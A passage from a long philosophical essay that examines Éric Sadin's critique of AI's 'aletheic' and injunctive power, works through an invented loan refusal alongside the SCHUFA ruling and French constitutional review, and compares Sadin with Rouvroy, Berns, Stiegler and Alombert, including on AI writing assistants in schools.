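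These reasons for trust are better for some tasks than for others. A driver who follows Waze finds out within the hour whether she got home quickly, so she trusts it from experience. An employer who lets software reject two hundred applicants never finds out how they would have done in the job. If he trusts the software because route planners work well, he is applying confidence from a task whose results can be checked to one whose results can't. Sadin's term "aletheic power", the authority to state what is true, covers both kinds of task, and would be more useful if he had distinguished between them.

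The rest of the book depends on the move from truth to action, which Sadin makes by distinguishing an exact result from a truth. He told Carmona that merely stating a truth calls on people to act in accordance with it, and that every truth therefore has a performative dimension. Philosophers call an utterance performative when saying it does something, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. In the IHU Unisinos interview, he compares AI with religion, whose dogmas both describe the world and demand obedience. Injunctive power is his term for the force with which a result calls for the corresponding action, and he thinks that with it technology has taken an "imperative turn".

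Most true statements don't call for any action. If rain is forecast for the afternoon, a walker goes home and a farmer happily stays at the window. Both heard the same forecast, so the call to act must come partly from what each of them wants. Likewise, an instruction from Waze is an order only for a driver who wants to arrive soon, and is just information for someone who is enjoying the drive.

Sadin then argues that the systems push people to act as quickly as possible, "delegitimizing the specific time of human examination", in Sutherland's translation. On this view, the pace leaves no time to think and also makes taking time look like a fault, so a manager who considers an automated recommendation for three days seems slow when she is being careful. Drivers do lack time at a motorway exit, though they could never examine much there anyway. The loss of legitimacy is more serious. A bank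 could easily take a week over a loan, so if it answers in forty seconds, somebody decided that it should. Sadin is probably right that customers and staff soon come to see a longer wait as a failure.

Usefulness supplies the aim that truth alone lacks. Pizarro Contreras explains that Sadin sees this as a legacy of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who hoped to calculate happiness by setting pleasures against pains. Software compares whatever it has records of, such as employees, suppliers or raw materials, and selects what offers the greatest surplus of benefits over drawbacks. It may find a link between the wastage of one material and the temperature of the workshop that no manager had thought to look for. Because the aim is built into the system, a result such as "supplier B" can serve as an instruction straight away. If supplier A once helped the company through a flood,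 this can affect the result only if somebody entered it.

Calling this utilitarian is generous to the companies. Bentham wanted everybody's happiness to count equally, whereas a purchasing program counts the purchaser's costs. Sadin knows this, since he holds, unlike Ellul, that economic powers direct technology. Somebody therefore chooses whose benefit the software calculates, but the five steps from the state of the world to an action leave out whoever makes that choice.

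### Three faculties and three grades of pressure

The argument presupposes a distinction Sadin made in 2016 between three abilities of AI, which he called its "triple faculty". AI can interpret a situation, for example by estimating a borrower's solvency. It can suggest an action, as when software recommends one subcontractor over another to a company, or a phone alerts its user to a nearby offer. And it can decide, by which Sadin means act without prior human approval, as high-frequency trading programs do. Machine learning strengthens all three abilities, because programmers write only the first version of a system and its performance then improves with experience.

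In his interviews about the 2018 book, Sadin sorted AI systems by how hard they press on people.

| Grade | Sadin's examples | What the person affected can do |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | A sports app that suggests a food supplement; a L'Oréal mirror that examines a face and recommends a product or a rest in the mountains | Ignore it |
| Imperative, or prescription | Software that picks job candidates, sets insurance rates or grants credit | Accept the result or apply elsewhere |
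| Coercion | Sensors and signals that tell employees which movements to make | Obey, or risk trouble at work |

Sadin calls the middle grade "imperative" in the IHU Unisinos interview and "prescriptive" when speaking to Carmona and Kukso. He thinks the coercive grade deserves far more study and protest than it gets. His example is Amazon, where, he says, employees receive orders through signals instead of from a boss, and the company reduces them to "robots of flesh and bone".

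The grades don't match the faculties. A trading program decides without giving anyone orders. A warehouse signal only indicates the next movement, so it is technically a suggestion, but the worker complies because the company can dismiss her. The same display in a fitness app would be mere incitement. The grade therefore depends on what can happen to a person who ignores the result, which is determined by contracts, money and law. The grades are mostly a list of the positions in which people encounter technology, although Sadin presents them as stages in its growing power.

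The grades also obscure who receives the order. With the L'Oréal mirror, the same woman gets the advice and buys the cream. In recruitment, any order goes to the recruiter, who gets the ranking and may still be free to overrule it, while the person harmed is the applicant, who gets a polite rejection.

Sadin claims in the IHU Unisinos interview that no earlier technology had the power to command, but drivers have obeyed traffic lights for about a century, and factory workers obeyed bells long before that. He could reply that a traffic light applies one rule to everybody, whereas the warehouse system works out an order for one worker at one moment. This difference is real, and Sadin has a separate term for it.

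### The right moment and the friendly voice

Sadin uses "kairos power", from the Greek word for the opportune moment, to mean the ability to respond to each event as it happens. Pizarro Contreras illustrates it with YouTube. When a viewer rates a video badly, the system changes its next suggestions, which narrows the gap between what it offers and what she accepts. Sadin expects this gap to shrink towards zero as programs correct themselves, until they no longer need human supervision.

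Good timing also gives the result more authority. A suggestion that arrives exactly when someone wants it seems to prove that the system has knowledge of her, but it may prove very little. A snack bar at a station exit can sell to hungry people all morning without any information about them. A shrinking gap between what the system suggests and what she wants doesn't show that it has identified her tastes either, because she may have come to like what it shows her. Since Sadin believes that these systems bend people's behaviour, he ought to prefer that explanation, but it makes the system's knowledge of people less impressive than he says it is.

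Trust grows further when the system speaks. Sadin finds it striking that machines acquired speech just as they were given the job of telling people the truth. The owner of a kitchen speaker that answers questions has an almost natural, bodily relation with it. In Sutherland's translation, Sadin says that nothing now prevents people from seeing such devices as "agents living their own lives", given the devices' growing power, how much people trust them, and how relaxed everyone has become around them. According to Sutherland, this produces a vicious circle. People trust the device because it seems human, feel their own limits more keenly when they compare themselves with it, and then rely on it a little more.

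Sadin told Carmona that companies would compete for presence, each trying to be at people's side on every occasion to point out the correct action. In the 2018 book he had predicted that chatbots and assistants would become almost the only interface between people and reality. Sutherland, who criticizes much else in Sadin's work, says this prediction once seemed fanciful but looks increasingly plausible.

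Sadin extends the idea from single users to the economy with what he calls an automated invisible hand. Adam Smith wrote that people who pursue their own gain end up serving society as though guided by an invisible hand. In Sadin's version, as Pizarro Contreras reports it, software guides them by constantly comparing people and goods and moving them around. For example, a delivery company that sends the nearest courier to the next restaurant coordinates hundreds of people who never speak to one another. But unlike Smith's invisible hand, this software has an owner. The company can adjust it, for instance by giving the best orders to couriers who never turn one down. Sadin's image suggests that no one is in charge, which supports his opponents' case more than his own.

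He also compares AI with the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that people who fear one another have good reason to submit to a ruler strong enough to keep order by punishment. Sadin's "algorithmic Leviathan" looks kinder. It consists of smart cities, connected household objects, Netflix's well-chosen suggestions and courteous assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Pizarro Contreras stresses that it can still coerce, now on a planetary scale. For Sadin, it belongs to a very old wish for perfect order, which he traces from Pythagoras, who believed that everything agrees with number, to the mathematician Laplace, who in 1814 hoped to master every state of the world by calculation. He says the French word for computer, *ordinateur*, is finally accurate because the machine now puts the whole world in order.

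The comparison with Hobbes fails on the question of why people obey. In the Latin version of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that authority, not truth, makes law, so subjects must obey the sovereign even when they think he is wrong. In Sadin's account, people obey because they think the result is right, and the power would lapse if they stopped believing this. That describes the driver with Waze quite well, but not the warehouse worker, who has to follow the signals even though she may find them idiotic. She is in the position of Hobbes's subjects, and her obedience has little to do with aletheic power.

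Sadin worries most about the effect on politics. Governments automate transport, schools, courts and their dealings with citizens, partly because it takes fewer staff and costs less. He thinks they are carrying out the dream of the Saint-Simonians, nineteenth-century French reformers who wanted a healthy "administration of things" to replace quarrels over power. He thinks politics consists of quarrels and uncertain choices. He told Carmona that the smart city is a world without a signatory, in which signals govern. A citizen who dislikes a decree can blame the person who signed it, but it can be hard to find out who is responsible for a loan refusal.

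### A loan refused at 8 per cent

Suppose a woman asks a bank for 10,000 euros (the figures here are invented). A credit agency's software estimates an 8 per cent chance that she will default. The bank doesn't lend to anyone above 7 per cent, so the clerk's screen shows "refuse" and he turns her down.

The 8 per cent is an estimate. If the agency has done its work well, about eight in every hundred applicants with her score will default and the rest will repay, but nobody can tell from the score which group she belongs to. Even if the estimate is accurate, "this woman won't repay" would be false of most applicants with her score. The agency's staff made choices in producing the estimate, such as which records to use and whether three months of arrears count as a default. But an 8 per cent risk doesn't by itself require a refusal, and another lender might gladly accept it.

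The 7 per cent is a policy, and the bank can derive it from its accounts. Say that it earns 700 euros when a borrower repays and loses 9,300 euros when a borrower defaults. It breaks even at the probability of default *p* for which

(1 − *p*) × 700 = *p* × 9,300,

so *p* is 700 divided by 10,000, or 7 per cent. At 8 per cent, the bank can expect 0.92 × 700 = 644 euros in earnings against 0.08 × 9,300 = 744 euros in losses. On average it would lose 100 euros on her.

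Suppose the bank closes some offices, and its lower costs let it earn 900 euros on each borrower who repays. The break-even point rises to 900 divided by 10,200, or about 8.8 per cent, and the same woman gets her loan. She would also get it from a public lender willing to lose 100 euros on average to serve people like her. In both cases, the facts about her and the software's estimate are unchanged.

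The refusal is an act carried out by the clerk, or by the bank's computer if there is no clerk. The order to refuse comes from the cut-off and the bank's instruction to apply it. The bank's managers chose both for profit. In this example, then, human beings decided who gets credit, in advance and for all applicants at once, although Sadin says in the IHU Unisinos interview that nobody believes any longer that human beings decide this.

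This weakens his theory less than it might seem to. The clerk's screen reduces the estimate, the cut-off and the instruction to one word, "refuse", which looks like a conclusion about the woman. The clerk may be sincere in telling her that the system won't allow it. The term "aletheic power" fits this case well, because the refusal presents a commercial policy as a fact. But Sadin's usual advice, to defend doubt when a machine's output is treated as certain, only helps her if the estimate is wrong. If it is right, she should be asking about the 7 per cent, which the screen doesn't show.

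The parts are harder to separate when software also sets the cut-off. The bank might let a program move it every night to whatever level would have earned the most over the past month. The managers would then have chosen only the aim, and nobody would have chosen 7 per cent instead of 6.8. Sadin has this kind of self-correction in mind when he writes about kairos power, and his description of an order without a signatory is more accurate here than in any of his own examples. Even so, someone at the bank would have approved the program and could switch it off.

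### What the law counts as a decision

A German case concerned this division of labour. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

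Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In its judgment of 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case reported that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with a poor score.

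The Court of Justice also recognized that, on SCHUFA's view that only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation of the automated decision from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made any decision. The bank would generally have been unable to give her an explanation either. Treating the score as a decision lets her seek one from SCHUFA. Automated decisions remain lawful under certain exceptions, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but that person can then at least demand that a human look at the case.

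Sadin has described for years how a supposed aid to decision becomes the decision, and here the EU's highest court recognises that this can happen. But the judges based this on how the bank uses the score, not on any power to command in the score itself. The same 8 per cent is a decision if the bank nearly always follows it, and only information if the bank weighs it against other things. Whether a clerk weighs it or just signs is a question of fact, and experiments on deference provide better evidence on it than the judgment does.

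In June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a data-protection law that allowed the administration to base more of its individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The senators who challenged it argued that self-learning algorithms, which change their own rules, would end up taking over the rule-making that belongs to public authorities. The Council upheld the provision because of its safeguards. The administration must state that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. Anyone affected can appeal, and the administration may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. It also may not leave a decision entirely to an algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

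The Council also required the authority in charge to have enough control over the program and its development to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the program processed her case. It concluded that the administration may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that authority's control and validation. A French public office that made hardship loans could therefore use a computer to apply a fixed cut-off of 7 per cent, but it could not let the program change the cut-off every night on its own.

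Sadin rejects this kind of remedy. He told Carmona that believing in regulation is lamentably naive, because liberal democracies now write their laws to support the data economy. The 2018 law gives his view some support, since it handed more decisions to algorithms and the Council let it pass. But the Council also insisted on an authority that knows the rule and answers for it, which Sadin says is disappearing. The stronger objection to the remedy is that the French ruling covers only public administration, while most people who apply for a loan go to a private bank.

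### Government without truth

*Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), by Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns, explains the same systems differently. Sadin borrowed from it without dealing with how far it conflicts with his view that algorithms govern people by telling them the truth. Rouvroy and Berns think that algorithms can govern without truth, and without addressing people at all.

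Their three stages largely match Sadin's four axioms. Organisations first collect data, much of it traces that people leave without meaning to communicate anything. Software then looks for correlations in the data, which are used to build profiles. Finally, organisations use these profiles to influence people's behaviour in advance, often by changing their surroundings.

Truth is no longer necessary at the stage of correlations. When a doctor says that smoking causes cancer, other doctors can test and dispute the claim, but a bank's profile built on midnight applications and missed payments contains no such claim. The bank needs the profile only to predict well enough to be worth using, and replaces it when it stops doing so, without anyone having to admit an error.

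The subject, meaning a person who can give reasons and answer for herself, also becomes dispensable. The software works with fragments of data, such as a purchase or the time of day, and with profiles that thousands of people share, rather than with individuals. Nobody asks an applicant for her reasons at any stage. Rouvroy and Berns regard this as a political loss, because having to explain themselves under a rule is partly how people become able to resist it.

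Rouvroy and Berns therefore disagree with Sadin more sharply than their shared vocabulary suggests. An injunction is addressed to someone who could in principle disobey it. Rouvroy and Berns describe a way of governing that arranges people's surroundings so that they seldom have occasion to disobey. They would expect the authority that Sadin calls aletheic to matter less and less, since people can click on a recommendation without believing it.

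In the loan example, Rouvroy and Berns better describe the estimate. The 8 per cent is a frequency among people who resemble the woman in certain respects, and anyone who takes it for the truth about her has misread it. Sadin better describes what happens at the clerk's desk, where somebody does misread it that way. The woman also receives an answer there and can dispute it, as OQ did all the way to the court in Luxembourg. A theory that leaves out the subject has trouble accounting for her. Neither theory explains much about the 7 per cent, an ordinary business decision of a kind banks were making long before they had computers.

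Sadin's account fits the example better overall because the example ends in a refusal, but a small change would reverse that. The bank could stop accepting applications and show its offer only to people whom the agency rates below 7 per cent. The woman rated at 8 per cent would see an advertisement for something else, so no clerk would mistake a number for the truth about her, and she would have no refusal to challenge in court.

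## The pharmacological view of technology as poison and remedy

The philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who died in 2020, would probably have considered the effect of automated lending decisions on the bank clerk before their effect on the borrower. A clerk who assesses borrowers himself learns something from each loan that goes wrong. If he instead spends ten years reading decisions off a screen, he forgets most of what he learned, and new colleagues never learn it. Stiegler called this kind of loss of knowledge proletarianisation and thought it had been happening since the first factories.

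Bernard Stiegler called every technology a *pharmakon*, Greek for both poison and remedy. He concluded that people who have lost knowledge to a machine should rebuild the machine and the institutions around it so that they practise their knowledge again, whereas Sadin mostly wants them to refuse the machine.

### Plato's objection to writing

The word *pharmakon* comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where it describes writing. Anne Alombert, a philosopher who works in Stiegler's tradition, retells the story in her essay *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (February 2025). The god Theuth offers writing to Thamous, king of Egypt, as a remedy for memory, since written records hold more than anyone can remember and outlive the people who made them. Thamous replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and repeat things they haven't understood. Alombert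 finds two further dangers in the passage. A culture stops developing when people only repeat what it has stored, and the sophists, who sold speeches, could memorize texts and recite them persuasively without caring whether they were true.

Both speakers are partly right, and the *Phaedrus* survives only because somebody wrote it down. Alombert concludes that no technology purely augments people. Writing both helps and harms people by relieving their memory. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that tools are neutral and their effects depend entirely on the user.

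In an interview, The Montreal Review's *Bernard Stiegler*, Stiegler said he started with what he called general organology, the study of how bodily organs, tools and social organisations affect one another, and not with Jacques Derrida's well-known commentary on the *Phaedrus*, although he had studied with Derrida. He said that a water technology that serves an industrial society well can destroy an economy in India. He later decided that "pharmakon" expressed the idea more clearly.

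### Memory outside the head

Stiegler's case for keeping tools rests on a theory of memory that he adapted from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Someone listening to a tune has to hold on to the note that has just passed, or she would hear only separate sounds. Husserl called this primary retention. Remembering the tune the next day is secondary retention. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler adds tertiary retention, any trace outside the brain, such as a score or a recording. These traces change the other two. A recording lets her hear the same performance again, and she notices different things the second time because she remembers the first.

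Stiegler says people have been producing such traces for two million years, so he thinks there has never been a human mind without them. In *Pharmacologie et prolétarisation*, Stiegler (2014) criticises even Derrida for failing to see how deep this dependence goes. Nobody can therefore recover an unaided human being by taking the tools away. Stiegler says that humanism, understood as the question of what humanity is, isn't a true question, because people keep becoming something else along with their technology.

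For Stiegler, the problem with the bank's software is that the people who work with it never have to learn the knowledge built into it. Dependence alone can't be the problem, because people have always depended on tools. A pupil who reads a proof in a textbook depends on knowledge that someone else wrote down, but she works through it until she can do the proof on her own. Stiegler calls the loss of this learning proletarianisation. He took the term from Marx's account of factory labour, but as he uses it, a well-paid analyst can be as proletarian as a machine operator.

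Stiegler describes three stages. Nineteenth-century machines took over workers' knowledge of how to make things. In the twentieth century, television and marketing replaced people's knowledge of how to live, meaning their habits, tastes and ways of dealing with one another. Digital systems are now taking over theoretical knowledge. His evidence for the third stage includes a 2008 article in *Wired* by Chris Anderson, who claimed that with enough data the scientific method was obsolete. Anderson was being provocative, and scientists did not stop making theories. Stiegler's other example is much better. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, defended himself after the financial crash. Stiegler took him to be claiming that nobody could theorise about an automated financial system any longer, and that he therefore hadn't been responsible for acting. The clerk makes the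 same kind of excuse when he says the system won't allow the loan.

Stiegler also emphasises speed. Digital signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, some four million times faster than nerve impulses, and he thinks they outrun deliberation. The comparison supports his point less than it seems to, because someone chooses how quickly decisions are made, as with the forty-second loan decision.

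### What people should do with automation

Stiegler (2015), in *La société automatique*, applied these ideas to the future of work. He presented the book's conclusions in a lecture at Durham in January 2015, which IIRA's *Bernard Stiegler* (2018) reproduces. He argued that societies can let automation take over more and more knowledge until nearly everything is automated, or they can use it to strengthen people's ability to "dis-automatise", or break with a routine when the situation calls for it. He did not object to routines themselves. A pianist can improvise only after she has practised scales until her fingers play them automatically.

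Following Kant, Stiegler separated analysis, which sorts things into categories, from synthesis, by which reason draws them together. Computers can take over the analysis, but interpretation means choosing between possibilities that the record leaves open, and he held that nobody could delegate it to an automatic system. Chatbots now routinely write interpretations of poems and contracts, so his view is more plausible as a claim about who is accountable for an interpretation than as a prediction of what software could produce. When a historian proposes a new reading of a letter, her colleagues dispute it, and she has to defend it or give it up. Stiegler thought new knowledge came from such disputes between peers.

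Stiegler's economic proposals start from a forecast that automation would destroy employment. When Kyrou (2015) interviewed him for the magazine *Society*, he said that this might be good news. He had in mind jobs that had already stripped people of most of their craft, so that workers replaced by robots lost their wages but little knowledge. *Proletarianisation isn’t working*, a review of the English edition of *La société automatique*, opens with such jobs at Foxconn's factory complex in Shenzhen, where fourteen workers killed themselves in 2010. The company hung nets between the buildings and then began replacing its workers with robots. In *Préface de Bernard Stiegler*, a foreword on the contributory society, Stiegler says that automation becomes deadly if people don't use the time it frees to increase their knowledge. He wanted willing districts to try this, above all for the young.

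The money would come from a contributory income, which pays people to develop their abilities on condition that they contribute to worthwhile enterprises. Stiegler's model was a French scheme, begun in 1936, that supports actors and technicians in the performing arts between engagements. An actor who learns a part during that time is working, though nobody employs her. Stiegler's groups planned a ten-year experiment with Plaine Commune, a district north of Paris. Stiegler borrowed the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capability, a person's real power to act, which income alone doesn't measure. Sen had pointed out that black residents of Harlem had a lower life expectancy than people in Bangladesh.

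Someone would have to decide which enterprises count as worthwhile, and officials with a million claims to process would be strongly tempted to let software score them. The plan also depends on the forecast of mass unemployment, while proletarianisation does not, because a clerk can lose his knowledge and still keep his job.

### Alombert on generative AI

Alombert finds all three of Plato's dangers in ChatGPT. Chatbot users hand over expression much as Greek citizens handed memory over to writing, but expression requires more of a person. Writing a letter, for example, involves drawing on one's own experience and imagining the reader. Alombert argues that language models also threaten cultural development, because they compute likely sequences of words and so eliminate whatever is original. Producers of false information, who can now generate it in bulk, take the place of the sophists.

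Her argument about originality is too quick. The likely next word depends on all the words before it, so a strange request can make a strange answer likely, and a text made of likely words needn't be average as a whole. She makes a better argument in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, a published conversation (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026). She says a weather forecast doesn't cause the storm, but when a writer accepts the ending that software suggests for a message, the prediction comes true because the software made it. If a million people accept the same ending for a thank-you note, their notes become alike, even if the software could have written a thousand different ones.

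In 2025 Alombert wrote that these toxic effects came from the near-monopolies that control digital writing and weren't intrinsic to it. In 2026 she called the industrial and economic model behind today's generative AI "intrinsically toxic". The statements are compatible because the first is about algorithms and the second about a business model. She doesn't think better habits, or even new owners, would be enough, because the technology's functions have to change as well. She and some colleagues built a tool that transcribes recorded speech so that researchers can search hours of video for a word and jump to the moment when someone says it. The researchers still have to listen and decide what the speaker meant, whereas a chatbot using similar technology could answer questions about the same videos without giving sources.

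Alombert's favourite large example is Wikipedia, where contributors argue over articles under public rules and correct one another. Stiegler liked it too, and noted that it relies heavily on bots for repetitive chores, which is roughly the division of labour he wanted. She adds Tournesol, a French platform where citizens rate videos for qualities such as clarity and reliability, and an algorithm recommends videos based on those ratings instead of viewing figures. Most people have heard of Wikipedia but not Tournesol, so she has shown that contributory platforms can work but not that they can readily replace commercial ones.

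Her proposals, most of them from the conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, are unusually concrete for a philosopher:

- Chatbots should not use the word "I". Alombert would treat it as a deceptive interface, like those that the EU's Digital Services Act already restricts on platforms.
- Users should see sources by default and be able to choose how a chatbot addresses them.
- Social networks should have to admit recommendation algorithms made by others, which she calls algorithmic pluralism.
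- Generative AI companies should pay into a democratically managed fund for good content and contributory platforms, since they took their material from everybody.
- Industry should build small, specialised models that run locally, for tasks that people have decided together to automate.
- Companies should study side effects before mass release, as drug makers do.

The first proposal addresses Sadin's concern that people trust talking assistants because they seem human. It would be cheap, and anyone could check whether a company complied. It might not change much, though, since Alombert herself says everyone tends to treat the objects around them as persons. The fund and the small models would do more to change who builds these systems and for what purpose. Sadin, who called faith in regulation naive, would doubt that any government would impose either.

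### Judgment and knowledge

| | Sadin | Stiegler and Alombert |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm lies | People let a system state the truth and then act on it | Tools and companies take over knowledge that people no longer have to learn |
| What people lose | Judgment | Knowledge of how to make things, live and think |
| Can a harmful tool become good? | Seldom; he looks for ways of living without it | Often, if its functions and business model change |
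| What to do | Refuse, and set limits | Redesign tools and institutions |

People can lose the freedom to judge without losing their knowledge, or the reverse. Sadin's complaint fits a loan officer with thirty years' experience whose bank now forbids her to overrule the credit score, so she still has her knowledge but no longer judges. Stiegler's fits a trainee who may overrule any score but doesn't know enough about lending to judge well. To address both complaints, a bank would have to teach its clerks about lending and then let them decide.

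Stiegler's theory applies less well to the refused borrower's complaint. She never knew how to assess loans, so the software has taken no knowledge from her. She lacks somebody who will answer for the refusal, and here Sadin is more useful. Alombert does quote the philosopher Georges Canguilhem's remark that talk of artificial intelligence conceals the decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine. That describes the bank's 7 per cent cut-off exactly, but it concerns responsibility, which has little to do with external memory.

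### A writing assistant at school

Suppose a school gives its fifteen-year-olds an AI writing assistant and asks them to write an essay on whether Antigone, in Sophocles' play, was right to bury her brother against the king's orders. One pupil types in the question, receives five tidy paragraphs, changes some of the words and hands in the result.

According to Sutherland, Sadin counts education among the places where people should practise refusal, and he wants schools to stop belittling the humanities. He would say that a pupil who has an AI assistant write five paragraphs on whether Antigone was right has not judged anything. The question has no exact answer, but the essay reads as if it gave one, and it spares the pupil the hesitation that was the purpose of the exercise. Sadin would object even more if the teacher marked the essay with software, because a comment such as "second paragraph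 weak" would then act as an order to rewrite it. He would want the class to read the play in print, argue about it, and write without the assistant.

This would make a good lesson, but it wouldn't do much about what the pupil does in the evening. Even if the school refuses to buy the assistant, she can still open a chatbot on her phone.

Alombert's answer depends on the pupil's age. She thinks people need to learn older techniques before using newer ones. Children should count on their fingers and write out multiplications before they get a calculator, and they should learn to write with a pencil, use syntax and construct an argument before they write prompts. Henri Verdier, one of the two people in conversation with her, mentioned that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship. Alombert and Sadin would therefore give a school nearly the same advice about a class of ten-year-olds.

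Alombert would change both the tool and the task for the fifteen-year-olds. On her principles, the assistant would not say "I" and would show where its information came from. It might run on the school's own computers and find passages in the play without drafting paragraphs. She also wants teachers to reward singular interpretations and collective work instead of individual performance on standard exercises. Four pupils could write the Antigone essay together and explain where they disagreed. Verdier pointed out that many French students already use AI actively, by loading their course notes into a model and having it coach them for exams, and Alombert would encourage this.

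Alombert believes that nobody can automate work that is singular and collective, so pupils marked on it would be less tempted to cheat. That seems far too optimistic. A chatbot can supply an eccentric opinion about Antigone, or invent a quarrel between four pupils, about as easily as it writes a conventional essay. Group work helps for another reason. When a pupil brings in a generated sentence, the others in her group can ask her what it means, and she has to answer for what she wrote. That responsibility is closer to Sadin's concern than to Alombert's.

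The hardest case for both is a pupil who speaks another language at home and has good ideas but weak French. Philippe Lemoine, the other participant in the conversation, asked whether AI could help such people fit in. Alombert agreed that it could to some extent, but warned that they might become dependent on it and that not everyone can pay for the best version. Refusing AI would disadvantage this pupil more than her classmates. Sadin's argument doesn't account for her, whereas a redesigned assistant could explain a correction and then let her write the next sentence herself.

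### The human being who never existed

Sutherland's main objection, illustrated by the driver's paper map, is that Sadin measures technology against a complete autonomy that nobody has ever had. By that standard, the properties of AI hardly matter, and the technology Sadin calls unprecedented is only the latest in a long series of impediments to autonomy.

The remedy then has no end, because a man who gives up his phone still has a watch and a tax number. Sutherland asks how, on this view, anyone could tell a truly free act from one that the system merely permits, and he concludes that Sadin can only urge people to keep purifying themselves toward an ideal they will never reach. The difficulty shows in Sadin's description of his 2018 book as a tool with which readers can better determine themselves, while they enjoy the touch of printed pages, away from the noise of the world. Printing is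 itself an industrial technique, so a reader who learns to judge with the help of a book is relying on technology, as Stiegler says people always have.

The objection is also political. Refusals achieve something when people combine them, which takes meetings, leaflets and phone lists. Sutherland complains that Sadin can't account for such means because he values the free individual at the expense of everything in between. He cites David Forest, who thinks Sadin leaves everyone to conduct their own affairs and so comes close to the anti-political talk of the technology companies. Sutherland still believes events have largely borne out Sadin's pessimism.

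Sadin himself mocked such appeals to "the human" in 2009, naming Plato, Rousseau, Heidegger and Guy Debord as offenders. He could evidently write about technology then without that picture of man, which raises the question of how much of his present case would hold if he dropped it.

Most of it would, if judgment is something that people learn by practising it.

Sutherland says that the humanities cultivate the faculties Sadin takes to be innate, and that critics should explain why people shouldn't automate certain activities. On this view, the Antigone essay matters because writing such essays makes pupils better at weighing a hard case. The school can compare a class that uses the assistant with one that doesn't, rather than comparing its pupils with a perfectly free being. It can ask whether the pupils can say why they wrote a sentence, notice when it is wrong and change it. Pupils who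 hand in five generated paragraphs usually can't do this, though those who look up a word in a dictionary can.

The reply works, but it would require Sadin to give up his sweeping condemnation. He would have to accept that some delegation is harmless, since few people regret losing the ability to work out a square root by hand, and say which judgments are worth keeping. He would have to base that choice on what pupils, clerks and citizens need to be able to do, and rely on evidence to show how much a given tool weakens those abilities. He could still insist that a person must answer for some decisions, such as a refusal of credit, however good the software is.

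### Which tools to refuse

The pharmacological view has the opposite weakness. If every tool is both poison and remedy, defenders of this view can always propose another redesign, and they may never tell anyone to do without the tool. *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2025), a collection of twenty contributions, aims to get beyond the "false alternative" of fascination and rejection, and its press sheet calls the rejection irrational and ignorant. But rejection is sometimes rational and informed, as when many countries sensibly banned asbestos, an excellent insulator that kills people.

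Stiegler's standard doesn't settle such cases. He wanted to value things by whether they create new possibilities (negentropy) or reduce them (entropy), but he admitted that what looks entropic from one angle looks negentropic from another. The school assistant may create possibilities for the pupil with weak French and reduce them for her fluent neighbour. He also said that people can often understand the long-term effects of a new technology only in hindsight, so that understanding would come late for these pupils.

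Alombert does reject some forms of AI. When Lemoine asked whether AI could exist in a wholly different way, Alombert said yes, but she meant other algorithmic technologies, not today's generative AI. She also rejects the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as unsustainable. But she decides these cases by her view of business models and functions, and the idea of the pharmakon contributes little. Suppose a city offered its residents a free chatbot without advertising. Nobody would exploit the pupil's attention for profit, but she would still get her five paragraphs. To object, Alombert would have to say that the tool replaces interpretation instead of supporting it, which is nearly the test Sadin's argument is left with once he drops his picture of man.

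Alombert could make more use of the comparison with medicine. Drug regulators assume that any drug can poison, but they still have grounds to reject some, because a manufacturer has to name the illness and show that patients do better with the treatment than without it. A school could similarly decide what its pupils should be able to write unaided by the end of the year, then compare classes that use the technology with classes that don't. Alombert's call for studies of side effects is a step in this direction, but she doesn't say what result would keep a product off the market or who would decide.

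Meanwhile the school has to choose by September. If Sadin is right that people seldom regain an ability they give up, it should refuse the assistant and wait for the studies, because it can't give pupils back a year in which they didn't learn to write, and it can still introduce the assistant a year later.

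## Generative AI and the call for refusal, 2022–2026

After watching how people took to ChatGPT, Sadin came to think that they seldom regain an ability they give up. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and Sadin told Libération (2025) that this date would probably count as decisive in human history. Machines had been taking over physical work for two centuries and, more recently, some mental work. Now anyone could type a request and receive a finished letter, and similar programs produced pictures and music. Sadin calls this the "intellectual and creative turn" of AI.

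Sadin's first book about generative AI, *La Vie spectrale* (2023), also covered the metaverse, a virtual world where Facebook's owner expected people to work and meet, but which few people used. *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, published in October 2025 and in Spanish in 2026, concentrates on generative AI.

In an article for Green Left, Sadin complained that the term "artificial intelligence" hides three different things. One is the kind of system that helps aircraft use less energy while people stay in charge, which he does not object to. Another is the AI of his 2018 book, which interprets situations and recommends responses. The newest kind generates sentences, images and sounds. His exemption for the aircraft systems counts against Sutherland's description of him as hostile to technique in all its forms.

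Generative AI also puts people in a different position. The woman whose loan the bank refused got a verdict she hadn't asked for, whereas a man who has a chatbot write his complaint to the bank asked for help and can change every word of the result. Nothing here resembles an order, so Sadin needed another account of the harm, and he found it in the fact that the man no longer puts his complaint into words himself. Sébastien Navarro, in *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, a review for À contretemps, notes that in 2018 Sadin denied that AI was an "anthropological rupture" and accused it instead of organising the end of politics. By 2025 he thought that a redefinition of the human being had already begun. This was partly a return to an earlier position, since "anthropological rupture" had appeared in the subtitle of his 2011 book.

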